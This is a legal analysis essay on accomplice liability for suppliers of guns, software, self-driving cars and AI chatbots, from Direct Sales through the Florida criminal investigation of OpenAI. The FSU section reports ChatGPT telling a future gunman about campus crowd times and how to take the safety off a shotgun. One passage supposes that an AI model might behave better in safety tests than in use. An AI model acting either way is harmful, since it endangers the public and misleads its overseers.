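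Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. Tate was selling it to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, so each month's supply would have lasted an average doctor at least 25 years.

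The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were using the company as a source. Direct Sales stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 but kept offering lots of 1,000 at a discount. It once sent Tate a note, printed in red, suggesting that he order ahead to take advantage of its prices. When the Bureau asked it to end the discounts, it lowered its normal price instead.

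The court decided that Direct Sales had both known about Tate's crimes and encouraged them. It also had a "stake in the venture", because it could have made those profits only if Tate was breaking the law. The type of product also mattered. A huge order for a restricted drug leaves the seller in little doubt that the buyer will misuse it, whereas a large order for sugar proves little because sugar has so many innocent uses. The court grouped hunting rifles with sugar and machine guns with morphine. It added in a footnote that a seller might keep supplying a known wrongdoer for some time without joining a conspiracy, if the seller did nothing to encourage the purchases.

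The court applied similar reasoning to online services in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case that relied on the traditional meaning of aiding and abetting. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their sites to recruit and raise money. The companies' algorithms also recommended ISIS material to people likely to watch it.

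All nine justices rejected the claim. The companies were generally aware that ISIS used their services, but they gave it no special treatment, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack. The court found no duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal purposes. It also worried that the family's argument would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

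### What the 2005 Act bars

In the late 1990s, American cities began suing gun makers over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005. It bars civil actions against makers and sellers of guns, ammunition and their components for harm caused by someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. Courts are still working out what the Act covers. In October 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026) reported a ruling that it does not cover magazines, which hold a gun's ammunition.

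The Act has several exceptions. For example, a customer can sue if a defective gun explodes in normal use or if the seller breaks a contract. A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Lawyers argue most about the "predicate exception", which applies if the company knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a legal cause of the harm.

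The Act covers only civil cases, so it does not protect anyone from prosecution. A state could charge a gun maker with manslaughter, although no prosecutor appears to have charged a major manufacturer over a shooting. The obstacles are the ordinary rules on complicity and causation.

### Mexico's case against Smith & Wesson

The most detailed ruling on whether a gun maker is an accomplice to its customers' crimes comes from a civil case. Mexico has only one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says as many as 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers. Aiding and abetting a gun crime is itself a federal crime, so Mexico could use the predicate exception if it plausibly alleged that the makers had helped shops sell guns illegally.

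Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers knowingly supplied corrupt dealers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, which then sold to dealers, and Mexico did not explain how a maker would know what a particular shop was doing. Mexico also did not itself say which dealers were corrupt. It cited a newspaper's list of the 12 shops whose guns turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, but the newspaper had said that those shops might rank high because they sold many guns or were near the border.

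Mexico also complained that the makers did not supervise their dealers. For instance, the makers could have barred dealers from selling guns in bulk or from private homes. Kagan replied that failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as helping with it unless the law imposes a duty to act, and federal law allowed both kinds of sale.

Finally, Mexico argued that the makers designed guns to appeal to the drug cartels. Colt sold a pistol called "El Jefe" ("the boss") and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Other companies sold military-style rifles, and the makers used serial numbers that criminals could remove. The court observed that many law-abiding people buy the same rifles, and that the Spanish names might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Federal law did not require permanent serial numbers.

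A stronger complaint would resemble the morphine case. Suppose federal agents tell a manufacturer that a shop in Arizona has sold 300 rifles to the same four people, and that Mexican police have recovered dozens of them. The manufacturer's sales manager then offers the shop a bulk discount and suggests ordering early. The complaint could name the shop, identify the sales and show that the manufacturer knew about them and encouraged more. If the manager only kept filling the shop's orders on the usual terms, the complaint might still fail. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that this could ever be aiding and abetting.

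Justice Jackson, writing separately, thought Mexico's basic mistake was to attack industry-wide practices without tying them to violations of particular statutes. Justice Thomas, in his own separate opinion, suggested that a plaintiff might need an earlier finding that the company was guilty or liable, because otherwise the company would have to defend itself against a criminal accusation without the protections of a criminal trial. If courts accepted his suggestion, many victims could not use the predicate exception until a prosecutor or regulator had won a case.

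### Lawsuits that the Act did not stop

In December 2012, a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. Nine families sued Remington, which owned the brand. They argued that its advertisements promoted the rifle for military-style attacks on people and so violated a state law against unfair trade practices. In 2019, Connecticut's highest court ruled four to three that this claim could proceed, but it rejected a claim of negligent entrustment.

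The families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington was bankrupt by then, and its insurers paid. The settlement shows that a lawsuit over marketing can be expensive for a gun company, but no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer, who had not bought the rifle himself.

A negligent entrustment claim is more likely to succeed when a shop knows something about a particular customer. In 2012 Janet Delana phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and within about an hour she had killed her father. Missouri's highest court let Delana's negligent entrustment claim proceed in 2016, and the shop settled for $2.2 million.

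Some states have tried to allow more lawsuits against gun companies by passing laws that fit the predicate exception. A 2021 New York law requires gun companies that sell in the state to use "reasonable controls and procedures" against illegal sales and misuse. *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*, a commentary by Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm that favours such laws, lists examples including precautions against theft and checks for straw buyers (people who buy a gun for someone else while claiming it is for themselves). The state's attorney general, local governments and some injured people can sue under the law.

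A federal appeal court upheld the New York law in July 2025. The industry had challenged the law before anyone enforced it against the companies in the case, so it had to show that no application of the law would be valid. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result because of earlier decisions but called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the 2005 Act. On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Stempel, 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*). The law therefore remains in force, but the refusal does not mean the justices agree with it.

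Ten other states have similar laws, by the industry's count, and the future of those laws is uncertain. In September 2026 another federal appeal court allowed a challenge to New Jersey's version to go ahead, according to Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, who thinks that law is invalid.

New York has used its statute against companies that sell parts for "ghost guns", which are guns without serial numbers that buyers assemble at home. The attorney general alleges that one of these companies, Indie Guns, advertised its products as "unserialized unregistered untraceable". If it did, the evidence is more like the discounts in *Direct Sales* than the pistol names in Mexico's case, because the company was promoting the feature most useful to a criminal.

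### The people prosecutors do charge

Prosecutors mostly charge people who are closer to the shooter than the manufacturer is. A straw buyer commits a crime by lying on the federal purchase form, whatever happens to the gun afterwards. Since 2022, straw purchasing has also been a separate federal offence, with a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. A dealer commits a federal crime by selling a gun to someone the dealer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is legally barred from having one. The prosecutor does not need to prove that the dealer wanted anyone to get hurt.

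These cases can still fail. In 2009 an Arizona judge threw out the prosecution of George Iknadosian, a Phoenix dealer accused of selling hundreds of guns to straw buyers who supplied Mexican cartels. The judge found no proof that any of the guns had ended up with someone legally barred from having one.

Prosecutors have recently begun to charge parents. In November 2021 James Crumbley bought a pistol for his 15-year-old son, Ethan. Four days later, the boy's school in Michigan called in James and his wife, Jennifer, because Ethan had drawn a gun and a bleeding body. They did not take him home or mention the pistol, and he killed four students that afternoon. Separate juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison.

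Colin Gray gave his son Colt a military-style rifle for Christmas, months after law enforcement had asked him to restrict the boy's access to guns. Colt kept a shrine in his bedroom to the gunman in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In September 2024 Colt, then 14, used the rifle to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Georgia. In March 2026 a jury took less than two hours to convict his father on 27 counts, including second-degree murder. On 30 July the judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to 6abc's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting* (2026). The prosecution had asked for 80 years and the defence for 10.

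The word "murder" is slightly misleading here, because second-degree murder in Georgia includes causing a death through criminally negligent cruelty to a child. The judge described all of Gray's crimes as crimes of negligence (Brumback, 2026, *Father who gave gun to school shooter will spend years in prison*). None of the three parents was an accomplice, because none wanted a shooting. They were convicted for their own carelessness, so the rules that protected the suppliers in *Falcone* did not apply.

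A prosecutor would struggle to use this approach against a gun maker. The parents had warnings about one boy and could have taken away one gun. They also had a legal duty to control their child. A manufacturer knows only that a small proportion of its customers will shoot someone. The killer's decision to commit murder also makes it harder to treat the sale as a legal cause of the death.

### Should gun makers have immunity?

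The best argument for the 2005 Act is that lawsuits without clear limits could end a lawful trade. A manufacturer that obeyed every law on making and selling guns might make a small profit on a rifle and then face a claim for tens of millions of dollars after a massacre. The *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), by the gun industry's lawyers, Clement, Murphy and colleagues, objects that under New York's law a court decides only afterwards which precautions were "reasonable". A company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, so it might refuse to supply lawful buyers, who in the United States have a constitutional right to own guns. The brief also quotes a senator who said in 2005 that a single lawsuit could bankrupt the whole industry. That prediction is hard to test because Congress passed the Act before the cities' lawsuits had produced large judgments.

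The best argument against the Act is that it gives manufacturers little reason to control who sells their guns. A maker profits as much from a sale to a trafficker as from any other sale, and if it never has to pay for the resulting crimes, even a cheap precaution costs it more than it saves. Precautions might achieve a lot, because crime guns seem to come disproportionately from a few shops. A federal study published in 2000 found that about 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the crime guns that investigators traced to dealers. Some of those dealers may simply have sold more guns overall, as the newspaper said of the shops on its list.

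Some evidence suggests that changing what a shop sells can reduce the supply of guns to criminals. In 1999, a Milwaukee shop with a reputation for selling crime guns stopped selling small, cheap handguns. Daniel Webster and colleagues later estimated that the number of new guns reaching criminals in the city fell by about 44%. This was only one shop in one city, and it acted after bad publicity rather than a lawsuit. But lawsuits have also put pressure on manufacturers. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed to impose rules on its dealers to end some of the cities' claims. Gun owners boycotted the company, and the agreement soon collapsed.

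Both arguments are compatible with a rule between complete immunity and liability for every shooting. A statute could list specific controls for manufacturers, such as cutting off a dealer after a certain number of proven illegal sales. That would address much of the industry's objection to a vague standard and still give manufacturers a reason to watch their dealers.

### How hosted AI differs from a gun

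An AI developer could defend itself much as a gun maker does, by arguing that its product is legal, that most people use it for ordinary purposes, and that it knows only that a small fraction of its many users are criminals. Mukherjee and Chang expect developers to borrow a defence from copyright law too. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell video recorders, even though some customers used them to copy programmes illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses.

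The main difference between a gun maker and a developer that hosts an AI model is how much control each has after the sale. Once Smith & Wesson has sold a pistol to a distributor, the company can't see who is holding the gun or stop it from firing. A developer that hosts a model runs it on computers it controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer's system receives every request and produces every answer. The system can refuse a request, and the developer can close the user's account.

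This continuing control weakens some of the arguments that defeated Mexico. Mexico could not explain how a manufacturer would learn about a shop two steps down the supply chain, but a developer may have the whole conversation on its servers. The Supreme Court also treated the gun makers' lack of supervision as a failure to act. A developer whose model writes instructions for a particular crime would find that harder to argue, because its own system gave the user that help.

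Continuing control alone does not make a developer guilty, however. Social media companies can also delete posts and ban users, and they still won in *Taamneh*. Lawfare criticises the court for calling the platforms passive without mentioning that they do this. A developer can also store a conversation without knowing what it says, since no employee reads most of what users type.

A developer would be in a harder position if an employee had reviewed an account, recognised a plan to kill someone and left the account open. Like the Crumbleys and Gray, the developer would have had a warning about one person and an easy way to cut off their access. But the parents had a legal duty to act, and a developer might not have one unless a legislature created it. Under the reasoning in *Direct Sales* and Mexico's case, continuing to serve a known wrongdoer on ordinary terms might not be complicity either.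 A Florida investigation into a chatbot's role in a shooting may test how far these rules protect a developer.

Open-weight models are much closer to guns. Their developers publish the trained model as files that anyone can download and run, so they cannot see later requests, refuse them or recall the copies. In some ways these developers have less control than a gun maker. A licensed gun shop must run a background check on its customer, but people can copy a model's files for free, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A prosecutor would therefore have to focus on what the developer knew and did before releasing the model. As in the Pinto trial, the jury might have no fixed standard for deciding whether the release was reckless.

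## Have makers of software and self-driving cars been prosecuted?

Courts have convicted people for writing deceptive code, for failing to watch a self-driving car and for running software that criminals used. No court appears to have convicted a company for the way its self-driving car drove. Since the Morris worm of 1988, prosecutors have charged people who release harmful code, but makers of lawful products have mostly faced legal trouble over what they told regulators.

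### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with engine software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

American prosecutors charged Volkswagen and individuals. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, according to Fortune (2017), and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and helped investigators. DW reported that a Detroit judge still sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, although prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and $20,000.

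Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, was sentenced to 84 months in prison and fined $400,000 (WGBH (2017)). His part in the crime was mainly to deceive regulators. A prosecutor told the court that Schmidt had several chances to tell them the truth and lied each time. His sentence was twice as long as that of Liang, the engineer who worked on the code, partly because Liang cooperated.

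The United States had charged eight people by the end of 2017, but five of them were out of its reach because Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to America. The FBI had arrested Schmidt when he travelled to Florida. German courts took much longer. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the head of drivetrain electronics two years and seven months, according to AP News' *German court convicts 4 ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences, and all four could appeal. The trial of Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health.

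Prosecutors had two advantages in these cases. The emissions limits were numerical, so nobody had to decide how clean a car ought to be. The code was also evidence of intent, because there is hardly any innocent reason to write software that detects an emissions test and pollutes more when there isn't one. An AI model might also behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use, but it could have learned to do so in training without anyone at the developer wanting it to. A prosecutor would then have to show that somebody knew about the difference and hid it.

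### Uber's safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The computer was driving, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. In the last six seconds before impact, the system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, according to early federal findings reported by WJCT. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking when the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. It relied on the operator to step in (Fortune, 2019), but the system was not designed to alert her.

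Police found that Vasquez's phone was streaming the television talent show *The Voice* until about the time of the crash. She looked up half a second before the car hit Herzberg. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018*.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so a neighbouring county took the case. In March 2019 its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. Polk sent the case back and advised getting expert analysis of what the driver should have seen that night. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

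The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this kind of outcome as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

The Uber case fits this description only in part. Vasquez's main task was to watch the road, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and a company that relies on them should expect lapses. Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for reducing the crew of its test cars from two people to one, rarely checking whether operators were paying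 attention, and not designing the system to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

Those findings might have supported a charge of criminal negligence against the company, or of recklessness if a manager had understood the danger. Polk gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office knows whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law too narrow. That makes her decision a poor guide to what another prosecutor would do.

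Prosecutors in California also charged the driver rather than the manufacturer after a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

### Cruise's false report

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to charge. In October 2023 a motorist in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

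Cruise's written report to the federal car safety agency left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors charged no employee and did not charge Cruise over the crash.

As with Boeing and Gree, the charge concerned what the company had told a regulator, and a prosecutor could prove it by comparing the report with the taxi's video. A case about the driving would have been harder, because pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and the taxi did so only because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

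The fine was a third of the $1.5 million civil penalty that Cruise had already agreed to pay the safety agency for incomplete reports. Cruise lost far more when California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is legally responsible for a self-driving car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through how the car drives itself. If the car signals the person to take over, that immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The immunity does not cover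 matters such as where the person leaves the car parked.

This rule would protect many drivers from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it does not make the company guilty of the driver's offences. If a car in self-driving mode goes through a red light, the Act treats this as a "traffic infraction" by the car. A car commits an infraction if a human driving the same way would have committed an offence, assuming nothing could be proved about that driver's state of mind. The government can then impose a civil penalty on the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

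The Act's main criminal penalties are for companies that mislead the regulator. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information when required. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but it has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the government also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

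Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years when someone dies or suffers serious injury. Suppose a company tells the government that its cars detect pedestrians as well at night as by day, although its own tests show that they often miss people in dark clothes. A year later, one of the cars kills a man in a dark coat on an unlit road. The prosecutor has to prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of this kind of incident and that such an incident caused the man's death, but not that the government would have kept the car off the road if it had known the truth. The company can escape the heavier charge by proving that its offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because it had since fixed the software. Section 25 would not apply if the car had killed the man by swerving off the road in daylight.

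Individuals can be guilty too. The government can require a company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company provides. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person is also guilty unless they can prove due diligence. The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim as a "culture of accountability". Other senior managers are guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence. The wording of section 25 suggests that people convicted in these ways could also face the 14-year offence, although the notes describe the false-statement version of that offence as one committed by the company.

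The nominated person resembles the responsible corporate officer in American food and drug law. The British rule is fairer in one respect, because a nominated person agrees to a defined task beforehand, whereas John Park learned at his trial how far his responsibility for the rats in his company's warehouse extended. But a company could nominate someone too junior to challenge its engineers. The regulations on who can be nominated will partly determine whether the rule prevents this.

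These offences were not yet in force in mid-2026. The government's online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June, still listed all of Part 1, which contains them, as "prospective". The permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses had begun in May, and a ban on marketing ordinary cars as "self-driving" was due to start in January 2027, according to *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027. First, Parliament has to approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard gives a jury more guidance than the one in the Pinto trial had, though it is less exact than an emissions limit.

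### Tornado Cash

Unlike Liang and Schmidt, who took part in a fraud by their own company, Roman Storm faced a case about crimes by strangers who used his software. Storm helped to create Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. Anyone can normally follow payments on the Ethereum network, but Tornado Cash users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders cannot easily link the deposit to the withdrawal. The pools run on code that nobody, including Storm, has been able to change since 2020. Some people used the service for ordinary privacy, but prosecutors said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $1 billion through it.

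In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and she heard arguments in April 2026. She had not ruled by late August, when she postponed a retrial on the undecided charges until 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

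The name of the offence is misleading, because prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm should have registered the business before the trial began. They argued instead that he ran a business that moved money he knew to be criminal, which the same statute forbids. This is easier to prove than aiding and abetting, because prosecutors did not have to show that Storm wanted the crimes to succeed. But Congress wrote the statute for businesses that move money, and no similar federal law makes it a crime to run a chatbot that the operator knows some criminals use.

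Storm's lawyers argued that he had lawfully written software that never took custody of anyone's money, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering (yyctrader, in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). Both descriptions could be partly true. Storm could not alter the pools, but he and his partners controlled the website most people used to reach them. We can't tell from the jury's verdict how much that control mattered.

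The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse. This claim is overstated, because the jury had to find that Storm knew he was helping to run a business that moved criminal money. But the Fund has a point, since anyone who publishes a popular privacy tool soon learns that some of its users are criminals. If that general awareness were enough to convict, few publishers would be safe. In February 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect software developers from such prosecutions, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

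A Dutch court had been stricter in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible for the crimes even though the code could not be changed, because he and his partners had chosen to build it that way. Pertsev appealed.

A developer that publishes an open-weight AI model could similarly argue that it no longer controls the model, but a court that followed the Dutch reasoning might reject that argument. The American case poses less risk to a developer that only publishes files. The risk would be greater if the developer also ran the website where most people used the model and kept earning money from customers it knew to be criminals.

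### Telegram and Pavel Durov

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and head of the messaging app Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Prosecutors alleged that Telegram was complicit in drug and gun sales and the distribution of child sexual abuse images, and that it had refused to hand over information required by law (Fortune (2024)). One of the alleged offences, from a 2023 French law, applies to people who knowingly let users sell illegal goods or services on their platform and who also either admit only users who disguise their connections or ignore their duties over illegal content. The maximum sentence is ten years if an organised group is involved.

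Durov denies the allegations. A year after his arrest, he complained that police had held him because people he had "never heard of" had used Telegram to coordinate crimes, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Telegram founder Durov criticises French investigation one year after arrest*. That would be a strong defence under American complicity rules, because the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from Twitter. The argument is weaker against the charge of refusing to hand over information, because that refusal would be Telegram's own conduct. Telegram also stores most ordinary chats on its servers, so it often has information to hand over.

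The case has not reached trial. Investigators questioned Durov for more than six hours in July 2026, and his lawyers said there was still no evidence to support the accusations (Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026)). French judges place people under formal investigation on "serious or consistent" evidence, which is much less than a conviction requires. They can still drop the case.

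The arrest seems to have changed how Telegram behaves. A month later, the company said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. French officials noticed better cooperation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). But this is only one company, and other governments were pressing it too. The threat of prison may also push the head of a messaging service to hand over information about users who have done nothing wrong.

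Paris prosecutors are now investigating how Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, came to produce sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Musk ignored their summons in April 2026 (Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026)).

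## Is an AI developer guilty when a user commits a crime with its help?

No court appears to have convicted an AI developer as an accomplice to a user's crime. Prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether they can bring such a case against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University (FSU). The evidence is unusually detailed because local prosecutors gave reporters the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, but the facts known so far fit the law of complicity poorly.

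### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, on the university's Tallahassee campus. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* puts the number injured at five. Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (2026) and the *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in a later civil case both put it at six, probably because they include someone hurt while running away. Phoenix Ikner, a student, faces two counts of murder and seven of attempted murder, a charge that does not require an injury. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will start on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

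Orlando Weekly reports that Ikner and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 13,000 messages since March 2024. He asked almost every day about things like homework, haircuts and relationships. He also talked about suicide and asked several times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. At 9:27 on the morning of the shooting, he asked how many victims it usually takes to get media coverage. ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths was often the unofficial bar for national attention. He then asked about "3 plus at fsu", and ChatGPT replied that such a shooting would almost certainly make the national news.

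Over about two hours, ChatGPT also told Ikner when the student union was busiest and how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun. After explaining that one type of ammunition would be dangerous in a shotgun, it asked what he planned to use it for and offered to recommend a suitable gun. At 11:54 he asked how to take the safety off a Remington shotgun, and ChatGPT told him. The shooting began about three minutes later, although the state says the gunman killed both men with a Glock. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* reported that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline at least once but apparently never challenged Ikner about the guns or the campus.

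Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also subpoenaed organisation charts and a list of ChatGPT employees. The demands listed there do not mention tests of the model's safeguards, which would be central to any charge that OpenAI knew they did not work.

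OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal. It said it found Ikner's account after the shooting and passed the information to the police.

Six days later Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killing of Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Prosecutors say the suspect, Limon's roommate, asked ChatGPT about putting human remains in a dumpster (WUSF, 2026). The timing of such questions matters legally because advice on hiding a body might help a killer if it comes before the murder, but advice given afterwards cannot make anyone an accomplice to it. At most the adviser would be an accessory after the fact, and only if they knew about the crime and meant to help the killer escape.

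On 1 June Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" deceptive practice, which under the statute includes any that the company should have known was deceptive. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

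By early December 2026, Florida had not announced any criminal charges against OpenAI. At the end of September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the charges as only possible.

### Would a person have faced a murder charge?

Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder. He was relying on Florida's law of principals. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quotes his summary of that law, that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it. The summary leaves out an important condition in Florida's standard jury instruction, that the helper must have had a conscious intent that the crime be done and must have said or done something intended to bring it about.

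Suppose a friend had answered all of Ikner's questions by text message. By 11:54, a friend who remembered the question about "3 plus at fsu" would have had good reason to fear a shooting. Prosecutors could plausibly charge that friend with murder, because juries can infer intent from what someone knew and did. But a friend who was careless, or who didn't believe Ikner was serious, would not have intended a killing. Manslaughter would fit better, because in Florida it includes causing a death by culpable negligence, roughly a reckless disregard for human life.

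The friend's guilt also depends on their having seen the whole conversation. If Ikner had asked a librarian about news coverage, a gun-shop assistant about the safety catch and a student guide about lunchtime crowds, none of them would have committed a crime. We don't know how much of the earlier conversation ChatGPT used for each answer. Orlando Weekly describes one occasion when it seemed to lose track of the age of a girl Ikner had told it about.

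Prosecutors might therefore have charged a person who gave these answers, as Uthmeier said, but they would have struggled to get a murder conviction without evidence of what that person wanted.

### Whose intent would count?

OpenAI would not automatically be guilty even if a person in ChatGPT's place would be. ChatGPT is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a crime that the law could attribute to OpenAI. It isn't an employee either, and vicarious corporate liability traditionally covers only people who act for the company. Just Security expects vicarious liability to extend to AI systems more often as companies use them to make decisions. Even then, a prosecutor in the FSU case would have to show that the model intended a murder, partly for OpenAI's benefit.

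The usual approach is to find an employee who knew of the plan, wanted it to succeed and helped. No public evidence suggests that such an employee exists. OpenAI says it identified the account only after the shooting.

The third possibility is to look for the company's intent in its policies, as two Australian judges did with the college that removed its enrolment checks. American criminal courts have not adopted this approach, and it might not help Florida if they did. The college profited from unsuitable enrolments, whereas OpenAI gains nothing from a shooting, even if it profits from a chatbot that answers almost anything. A policy of answering too freely might show that the company was indifferent to crime, but not that it wanted crime to happen.

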